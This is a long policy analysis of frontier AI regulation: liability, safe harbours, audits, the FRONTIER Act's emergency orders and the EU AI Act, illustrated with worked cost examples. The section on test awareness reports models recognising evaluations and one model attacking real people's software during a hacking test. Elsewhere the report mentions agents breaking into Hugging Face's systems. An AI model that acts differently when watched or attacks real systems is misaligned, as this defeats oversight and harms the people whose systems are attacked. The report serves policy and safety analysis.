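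Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 does not mention the duty of care or liability, so the veto is weak evidence that a duty of care is unworkable. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) did not believe the stated reasons, since a bill that also covered small models would have been even less likely to be signed. Legislators still became more cautious after the veto. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that the main state bills of 2025, including California's SB 53, moved away from liability and towards transparency.

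### New York's release ban

New York's legislature kept a rule about unreasonable risk in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the rule would have barred large developers from deploying a model in the state if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 does not include this ban.

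The ban would have been hard to apply, as the running example shows. At a 2 per cent chance of danger, the expected harm of $400 million exceeds the $300 million cost of a hold, so immediate release is unreasonable under the Hand formula. At a 1 per cent chance, the expected harm is $200 million and the same release is reasonable. To enforce the ban, the state would have had to persuade a court that the chance was above 1.5 per cent, but no available test could measure it that precisely. A cautious developer would have had the same difficulty deciding whether it could release the model.

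### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer that meets stated conditions from some or all liability. Proving negligence is then no longer enough for an injured person to hold that developer liable.

Ball proposes a duty of care for developers that volunteer for private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer that chose one of these bodies and passed an audit every year would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could not have relied on it after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

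In the grid example, the factory owner would have to prove gross negligence, rather than ordinary negligence, to recover anything from the developer. The owner could still sue the criminals if the police found them and they could pay damages.

Ball also suggests weaker protection for large harms. Full protection might apply only to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage, and above that limit a certified developer would have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. But the presumption may add little, because the injured person in a negligence case already has to prove a lack of care. Their burden of persuasion stays the same if they can rebut the presumption by showing that carelessness was more likely than not, though it would be much heavier if the law required clear and convincing evidence. A drafter who uses this presumption has to state which standard of proof applies.

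The limit would also produce odd results, such as letting victims of a $600 million attack, but not a $400 million one, sue for ordinary negligence. Ball acknowledges that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit began.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, took a similar approach. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private certifying bodies, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. As in Ball's proposal, the public's protection would have depended on how demanding the certifiers were.

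Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and a power company is not liable for what customers do with electricity. He also thinks lawsuits compensate people badly. By the estimates he cites, only about half of the money in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Because lawyers pursue whoever has the most money, a frontier developer could also have to pay for the carelessness of a small company that built a product on its model.

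Critics can answer that phone and power companies are heavily regulated, as Ball notes, and that a phone line does not teach its user how to commit a crime. Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear reactor operators, by contrast, remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The vaccine comparison also supports a compensation fund, which Ball's outline does not include.

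Another objection is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that if the government revoked a negligent certifier's licence, every company it had certified would lose its protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. He calls revocation a blunt instrument, and officials might hesitate to use it against companies that had done nothing wrong.

A voluntary scheme may also miss the companies that most need oversight. Suppose certification requires the $30 million safeguard. A developer with $500 million faces an expected liability of only $10 million if it stays out and skips the safeguard, so it has no financial reason to join. Ball expects business customers to value certification, which could make joining worthwhile, but not for a company that publishes its model weights and has few customers to lose.

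### Liability bills in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed U.S. federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, would make it easier to sue AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The last ground is strict liability, which would apply even if the developer exercised "all possible care".

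The claimant would still have to prove that each claim is more likely true than not. A design claim normally requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The factory owner could point to the $30 million safeguard, but would need an expert to show that it worked. Courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, though this would help more with familiar failures than with unprecedented ones.

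wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. According to PolicyRisk, Senators Peter Welch and Angus King have been cosponsors since March.

The Illinois General Assembly has considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under the bill, a qualifying developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting on its own. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a report on the model. It could also qualify by having such a protocol and either accepting the EU's code of practice or signing a testing agreement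 with a federal agency.

If criminals used a model to make a chemical weapon and did $2 billion of damage, a developer that had carelessly left out a $30 million safeguard would owe nothing, but it could be liable for all of the damage if the total were $900 million. The bill thus does the reverse of Ball's weaker version, which gives developers less protection as the harm grows, and it removes their financial incentive to take care to prevent the largest harms. The bill also does not specify who must prove recklessness or its absence. If the injured person has to prove it, they would need evidence of what the developer's managers knew.

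*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, and Weil called it "pretty indefensible". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require published safety plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

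Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports an advocacy group's finding that 90 per cent of Illinois residents polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though that wording encourages people to say they are opposed. SB 3444 went to a Senate committee on 18 February 2026, and PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* gives a committee deadline of 24 April. Experts told Munis the bill was unlikely to pass.

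Interest grew in Washington after the summer's hacking incidents, and in September Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were debating a federal duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would put the burden of production on them before anyone was injured. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If weak proof were enough to justify blocking a model, the duty of care would come close to affirmative safety.

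Two narrower proposals followed in October:

- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

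Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

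### Is a vague standard a strength?

A duty of "reasonable care" leaves open which filter a developer should install. Supporters see this as an advantage over a compute threshold written into law, because the standard can rise as practice improves, without a new statute. If most leading developers adopt a better way to protect model weights, a court can expect it of the others.

Industry practice can also get worse. SB 1047 would have let courts compare a developer's protocol with those of its rivals, and several companies have since made their safety promises depend on what rivals do. If they all relaxed their safeguards, each would still look as careful as the others. The tugboat decision allows a court to find a whole industry careless, but an injured person first has to show that a better precaution was available and affordable.

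Ball, arguing the developers' side, says that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first substantive standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so developers would learn little from them. Catastrophes are rare, so they produce even fewer precedents.

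The grid example suggests that vagueness may harm the public more than it harms developers. A developer that installs the $30 million safeguard still has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of damage, so its expected liability would be only $4 million even if a court always decided that it should have done more. A developer that skips the safeguard saves $30 million, and its expected liability reaches $40 million only if a court is certain to call the omission negligent. If the developer thinks the chance of that finding is under 75 per cent, it will skip the safeguard and leave the public with the risk.

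This calculation leaves out legal fees, lawsuits over small harms and managers' fear of bankruptcy, all of which could make developers too cautious. It also leaves out court orders, which can delay a release. In the running example, a one-month delay costs the developer and its users $100 million, far more than the expected damages.

Published standards can remove some of the doubt about what counts as reasonable practice without fixing the answer in a statute. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have potential legal force because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. Binding rules can serve the same purpose. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that breaks an applicable safety rule would count as defective, while compliance would be evidence in the developer's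 favour without guaranteeing that it wins.

A drafter could write into the duty of care a few precautions that every frontier developer must take, such as testing for help with biological weapons and protecting the weights against theft. Omitting any of them would automatically be a breach, so an injured person would have to prove only causation and damage. A developer that took them all would still have to adopt better practices as they emerged, but it would know the minimum before it released anything.

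## Checking the evidence and stopping a model

A list of required precautions does little unless somebody checks that the developer took them. An outside checker can ask whether the developer followed its own safety framework, whether that framework is adequate, or whether the model is acceptably safe. These are different burdens, and a developer can meet one while failing the others.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to withholding a model if more than 30 of 100 volunteers complete dangerous laboratory tasks with the model's help. Twenty succeed, and the developer releases the model. An auditor with the test records can confirm within days that the developer followed its framework. To decide whether 30 was a sensible limit, the auditor needs some knowledge of biology and a standard to compare the limit with. (The draft commitment on biological weapons would have allowed one success.)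 To decide whether the model is acceptably safe, the auditor also needs to know how well the filters work, whether the volunteers resemble real misusers, and whether the tests missed some other danger.

A developer can use records to prove compliance, even to a very high standard of proof, but it may currently have no way to prove safety to any demanding standard. Compliance audits therefore appeal to legislators, although a dangerous model can pass one.

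### Optional and mandatory checks

| Rule | Outside check | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | Whatever the developer asks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit | Whether the developer follows its safety protocols and the law |
| EU code of practice (signatories only) | Outside evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | How dangerous the model is |
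| FRONTIER Act bill, large developers | Yearly audit | Whether the developer follows its framework |
| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developers | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement and met fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added a similar one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Under both laws, customers can draw their own conclusions if a developer discloses that it used no outside evaluator. But a developer that does use one chooses both the evaluator and the questions.

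Illinois made the audit compulsory and set rules on the auditor's access to information and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the bill, compares AI auditors with accounting firms. It cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts, to show how much an auditor can lose. But the case also shows that a respected auditor can approve false accounts for a client that pays it well.

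Illinois requires AI audits, although no one has settled what an AI auditor needs to know. California and Virginia have focused first on the auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids unregistered firms from selling AI audits. An early version of the state's SB 813 would have helped certified developers in court, but the bill now calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards. Virginia's legislators told a state commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors.

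The EU's AI Act does not require outside evaluation, but the code of practice does, with two exceptions. A developer that has signed the code can skip the evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The developer can also skip it after searching early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finding none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. This is better than ignoring the missing evidence, but the developer decides how much the uncertainty matters.

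Government staff could do the checking instead. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) reviews a proposed federal framework that would rely on private assessors. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The framework would also make developers submit models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The same default applied to new chemicals before 2016, so production could begin if the EPA did not respond.

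### Two levels of checking in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, treats whether a developer follows its own framework separately from whether that framework is adequate. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted records, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

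Very large developers would also hire a licensed independent verifier, which would report to the developer and the under secretary of commerce at the same time, at least every six months. If the verifier recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough.

The bill does not require any of this to happen before a release. A developer could release a model in March and receive the verifier's next report in June. The penalties apply to a developer that fails to respond to recommendations, but later regulations would determine when a developer must carry them out. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and only the secretary can stop the model.

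The verifier has mixed incentives. To get a licence, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry, yet it may depend on one or two very large clients. If a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, the under secretary must revoke its licence unless the verifier shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out properly. That rule gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing. But victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. The main risk to a careless verifier would therefore be losing its licence.

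### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The calculations earlier in this report also compared harm with benefit, but they counted only the benefit lost during a hold, while the bill counts all of the model's benefits.

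Suppose the model with a 2 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of harm would bring $5 billion of benefits over its life. The expected harm is $400 million, so the model passes easily, and it would still pass if the chance of harm were 24 per cent. But at 2 per cent, a three-month hold that removed the danger would cost $300 million, less than the expected harm it would prevent. Because the bill's test only compares releasing the model with not releasing it, a developer can pass while leaving out a cheap precaution that any court applying the Hand formula would expect. A drafter could close this gap by also requiring every safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

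The estimates are also a problem because the developer has the sales forecasts and knows most about the model. The verifier proposes a method for weighing the benefits against the risk, and the under secretary approves the method when granting the licence. If the developer persuades the verifier that the benefits will be $10 billion instead of $5 billion, the highest chance of danger a model can have and still pass doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. The bill does not specify whether the developer's profits count as benefits, or how to treat benefits that a rival's model would have provided anyway.

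The FRONTIER Act also does not assign the burden of persuasion, which would determine who loses if nobody can estimate the risk. The default is release. The verifier would have to describe the limits of its assessment, but an inconclusive report would not stop a release. The old pesticide presumption also let benefits outweigh risks, but it required the manufacturer to show that they did.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this clause targets laws such as Illinois SB 315. Companies would then follow one set of rules, but a frontier developer below the federal spending or revenue threshold would not have to undergo an audit.

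### The White House accord

The largest American companies have meanwhile promised audits without a statute. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

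- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems

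The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

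The auditor therefore arrives up to a month before the standards, which the company itself writes. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A bad audit would not automatically affect a release.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that officials announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The promise may still have some legal force, since regulators can treat a false public claim about safety practices as deceptive. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued for liability and regulation instead,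 because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public.

The most specific criticism comes from Desai (2026), who writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its audit. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain business from the accreditation she recommends. Her objection is still sound, and the FRONTIER Act's rules on fees and financial interests would answer part of it.

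### When a model suspects a test

Better auditors would still depend on tests and monitoring. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before release. Its results indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some models also often suspect that they are being tested.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining internal signals in Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the signals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far,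 or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

Bad results are easier to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a British government test of its hacking skills. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks nothing is real. A developer should therefore not be able to dismiss a failed test by showing that the model suspected it was being tested.

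A clean result is less reassuring if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well. In the running example, the $20 million test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and only 4 of the 886 models that pass are dangerous, or 0.45 per cent. If half of the models it would have caught recognise the test, it catches only 40 per cent, and 12 of the 894 models that pass are dangerous, or 1.3 per cent. The expected cost of testing then rises from $134.2 million to $291.8 million per model, almost as much as holding every model. If about 60 per cent of the models it would have caught recognise the test, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is just above 1.5 per cent, the point at which a three-month hold pays for itself, so the official should hold even the models that pass.

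A flag remains useful even when the test catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models, because a flagged model still has a 7.5 per cent chance of being dangerous.

The law could make the developer responsible for this uncertainty. It could require the developer to report how often the model suspected a test, and to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored ordinary use. A clean result would count for less if the developer could not show that the two were similar. A compliance audit would not detect such a difference, because it would only confirm that the developer had run the test.

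### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

When a check finds something alarming, someone needs the power to stop the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill requires the risk to be present or impending, foreseeable and material, but the catastrophe itself need not be close. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might therefore qualify on the day of its release, though the bill sets no numerical threshold for "material".

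Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The order requires only a preliminary determination, but the developer must first get a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order lapses by 15 April. To keep the model off the market after that, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days, until 14 July. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

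At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is far less than proof that something is more likely than not. The secretary may also appoint the hearing officer. A developer that loses can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C., but the court can set it aside only if it is unlawful or arbitrary. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. Although the government has the formal burden of proof, the developer bears most of the consequences of uncertainty for the first few months.

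The running example gives some support to this arrangement. At $100 million a month, a 45-day order costs $150 million and pays for itself if it removes a danger with a probability above 0.75 per cent. If the two orders together run for 135 days, the cost is $450 million and the break-even probability is 2.25 per cent. It therefore makes sense to require little evidence for a short stop and more for a long one. A model flagged by the better test has a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify either.

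Stopping a model that people already use may do much more harm than delaying a new one, because hospitals and businesses may depend on it. The secretary could limit an order to particular users, uses or forms of access, for example by suspending an agent's ability to act on the internet while leaving the chatbot available.

Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day, about nine times its lost daily profit in the example, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

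### Other ways to stop a model

| Power | What officials must show | The model's status during a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk, if the developer asks for a hearing | Suspended or restricted |
| EU urgent measure | An urgent risk of serious damage, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach | Suspended or restricted |
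| EU ordinary measure | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Available until the Commission acts |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A case that persuades a court | Available until the court orders otherwise |
| June 2026 export-control directive | Possibly very little | Closed to people who were not US citizens |

The European Commission can order a developer to comply with the AI Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can first run its own evaluation, with outside experts and access to the model, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's evidence. A developer that ignores such an order risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to justify stopping a model, but the law already requires the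 developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, so officials can often cite missing or poor safety work instead of proving that a catastrophe is likely.

SB 1047 required developers, before training began, to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every copy they controlled. Their safety protocols had to describe when they would do so, and they had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement did not cover copies outside their control, which protected developers who publish weights but meant that those copies could keep running after a shutdown.

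CSIS describes the shutdown duty as one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, and notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order to stop a model without requiring the developer to build a way to comply quickly. A developer whose agents were running on thousands of customers' machines might need days to stop them. A bill that allows such orders should also require developers to have the ability to shut their models down.

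The US government has already cut off some access to models without using any of these procedures. Its directive of 12 June 2026 was an export control that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. The main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. If the government issued the directive under that statute, Anthropic had little chance to make officials justify it. Citizenship is also a poor guide to who might misuse a model, since the directive shut out British security researchers while leaving American criminals with access.

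The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers a hearing and a time limit. But the restriction applies only if the risk is a substantial part of the official's reason, so an administration could issue a similar directive and cite foreign espionage instead.

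### The Benzene decision

American courts may require an agency to show significant danger before it acts, even if Congress did not clearly require this. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1980 decision on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had evidence of harm at high doses but little at 10 parts per million or below. It assumed that no dose was safe and set the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet.

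The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. The agency did not need scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. For example, he suggested that a one in a billion chance of death could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

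OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. This supported the limit of 1 part per million, which the agency restored in 1987. The physicist William Nicholson and the physician Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above that limit during the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

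The Benzene decision interpreted one statute, so Congress can choose a different burden of proof for frontier models. If Congress leaves the burden unclear, a court could apply the Benzene approach, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

A 2 per cent chance of a disaster looks significant compared with Stevens's one in 1,000. But if the disaster would kill 2,000 people in a country of 300 million, each resident's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 7.5 million, which is nearer to his one in a billion. A statute therefore has to specify whether officials should measure the chance of a disaster or the risk to each person.

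Officials would also need evidence for the 2 per cent figure. OSHA could study workers who had breathed more benzene and estimate the effect of smaller doses, but nobody has similar data for frontier models, and developers control much of the existing evidence. To make the power to stop a model usable, the law could allow a 45-day order when officials have reasonable grounds to suspect a stated danger, and let them count a developer's failure to run a required test as such grounds. For any longer order, the government would have to show that the chance of disaster exceeded a limit set in the law, unless the developer still had not run the test.

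## Comparing the burdens on two developers under five regimes

A rule that is a minor expense for one company can be unaffordable for another, so a drafter should test it on at least two. This section uses two invented American developers.

Developer A trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $3 billion a year, and over the past 36 months it has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. It sells access to the model, which it runs on its own computers. Developer B trained its model with 4 × 10^25 operations, earns $20 million a year, and publishes the weights for anyone to download. Both plan to release their models in the United States and Europe on 1 March 2027. Neither company's tests have settled whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen.

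### Which rules apply, and from when

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developer A is a large frontier developer under both laws. Developer B is below their compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so it has no obligations under either.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California's law inspired the Illinois and New York frameworks, and this comparison assumes that the Illinois law also covers A but not B. Summaries of the other state laws have often been wrong, so the enacted text is a more reliable source for the Illinois starting date and maximum fine.

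The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A and B each used more than 10^25 operations to train their models, so the AI Act presumes that both models pose systemic risk. B therefore cannot use the exemptions for open-source models. The table assumes that both companies have signed the EU's code of practice.

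The FRONTIER Act would treat A as a very large developer and leave B out, but it is still a bill. It was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees that day, and the House had taken no further action on it by early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 November three other House members published a competing plan, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

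| Regime and developer | What the developer must show | To whom and when | Maximum penalty | Does release go ahead if nobody knows whether the model is dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: A | That it has a safety framework and follows it, and what its risk assessments found | The public, by release; Cal OES, after incidents and normally every three months on internal use | $1 million per violation | Yes |
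| New York RAISE Act: A | Much the same as in California | The public, by release; a state office, within 72 hours of an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315: A | Much the same, plus compliance with its protocols and the law | The public and the state; an outside auditor every year | See the enacted text | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code: A | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks, and finds what remains acceptable | The Commission, within two weeks of meeting the threshold and again by release; usually an outside evaluator | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (for A, about $90 million) | Nobody has to approve it, but A has promised to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |
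| EU AI Act and code: B | The same, unless it shows that its model is well behind the most advanced | The same | €15 million | The same |
| FRONTIER Act bill: A | That it follows a framework meeting federal minimums, and that its safeguards are adequate | The public, by release; an auditor every year; a licensed verifier at least every six months; the Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order | Yes, unless the secretary of commerce orders otherwise |
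| All four American regimes: B | Nothing | Nobody | None | Yes |

None of the five regimes makes a developer wait for official permission. The EU's code comes closest to reversing the default of free release, because its signatories promise not to proceed unless they judge the risk acceptable. However, A and B make that judgement themselves, and a court or the Commission would examine it only later.

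The penalties differ far more than the duties. A single Californian fine of $1 million equals about three hours of A's revenue and is smaller than many of its ordinary bills. The EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a month could cost A $30 million, and defying an emergency order would cost A more each day than it earns in a day.

The EU's maximum fine of €15 million is more than three-quarters of B's annual revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so B would be unlikely to pay that much. On paper, though, B faces a larger maximum fine relative to its size than the bigger developer does.

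### If B's model proves as dangerous as A's

Suppose that on 1 September 2027, six months after release, university researchers show that B's model gives novices as much help with a pathogen as A's does. B had used a fifth of A's compute, and better training methods made up the difference.

Nothing in the three state laws would have led B or any official to discover this earlier, because B had no duty to test for it and officials had no file on the model. The researchers could send their findings to Cal OES, whose portal accepts reports from the public, but California's attorney general would have no safety framework to enforce against B. State officials could recommend a lower threshold in their next annual reports. A new statute would follow months later at best, and the state could not use it to recall the weights.

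Federal officials could do little more about B if the FRONTIER Act had passed. The under secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover B, and the secretary's emergency orders apply only to models above the threshold. The clause that bars other federal ways to stop a model for catastrophic risk also applies only to those models, so officials could try another power against B, such as export controls. However, anyone who wanted the model could already have a copy.

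The EU would have had a real chance to find the danger before release. B had to notify the Commission when it expected to pass 10^25 operations, and then evaluate the model as one with systemic risk. But B could plausibly rebut that classification by pointing out that A and others had used at least five times as much compute, and by submitting benchmark forecasts that put its own model well behind theirs. If the Commission accepted this, B's extra duties would have ended, perhaps before anyone ran the test that would have revealed the danger. After the researchers published their results, the Commission could classify the model again and restrict it on the EU market, but it could not delete copies already on people's computers.

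Until September, the public carried almost all of the risk from B's model. At the running example's 2 per cent chance of danger, the expected harm from each model is $400 million. If victims won every case, and A could pay $3 billion in damages and B could pay $20 million, A would expect to pay $60 million, or 15 per cent of the expected harm from its model. B would expect to pay $400,000, or 0.1 per cent.

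The discovery would also prevent less harm in B's case. If the harm from a dangerous model builds up evenly over two years, A can prevent three-quarters of it by switching off its service after six months. B can only publish a warning and hope that people who downloaded the model for honest reasons stop sharing it.

Leaving B out at the start may still have been reasonable, given what California's legislators knew at the time. If only one in 1,000 models of B's size is dangerous, the $20 million test costs more than it saves, by the earlier calculation. A rule that prevents officials from acting once they know more is harder to defend, and a temporary power to designate a smaller model would impose little burden until officials used it.

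### What compliance costs

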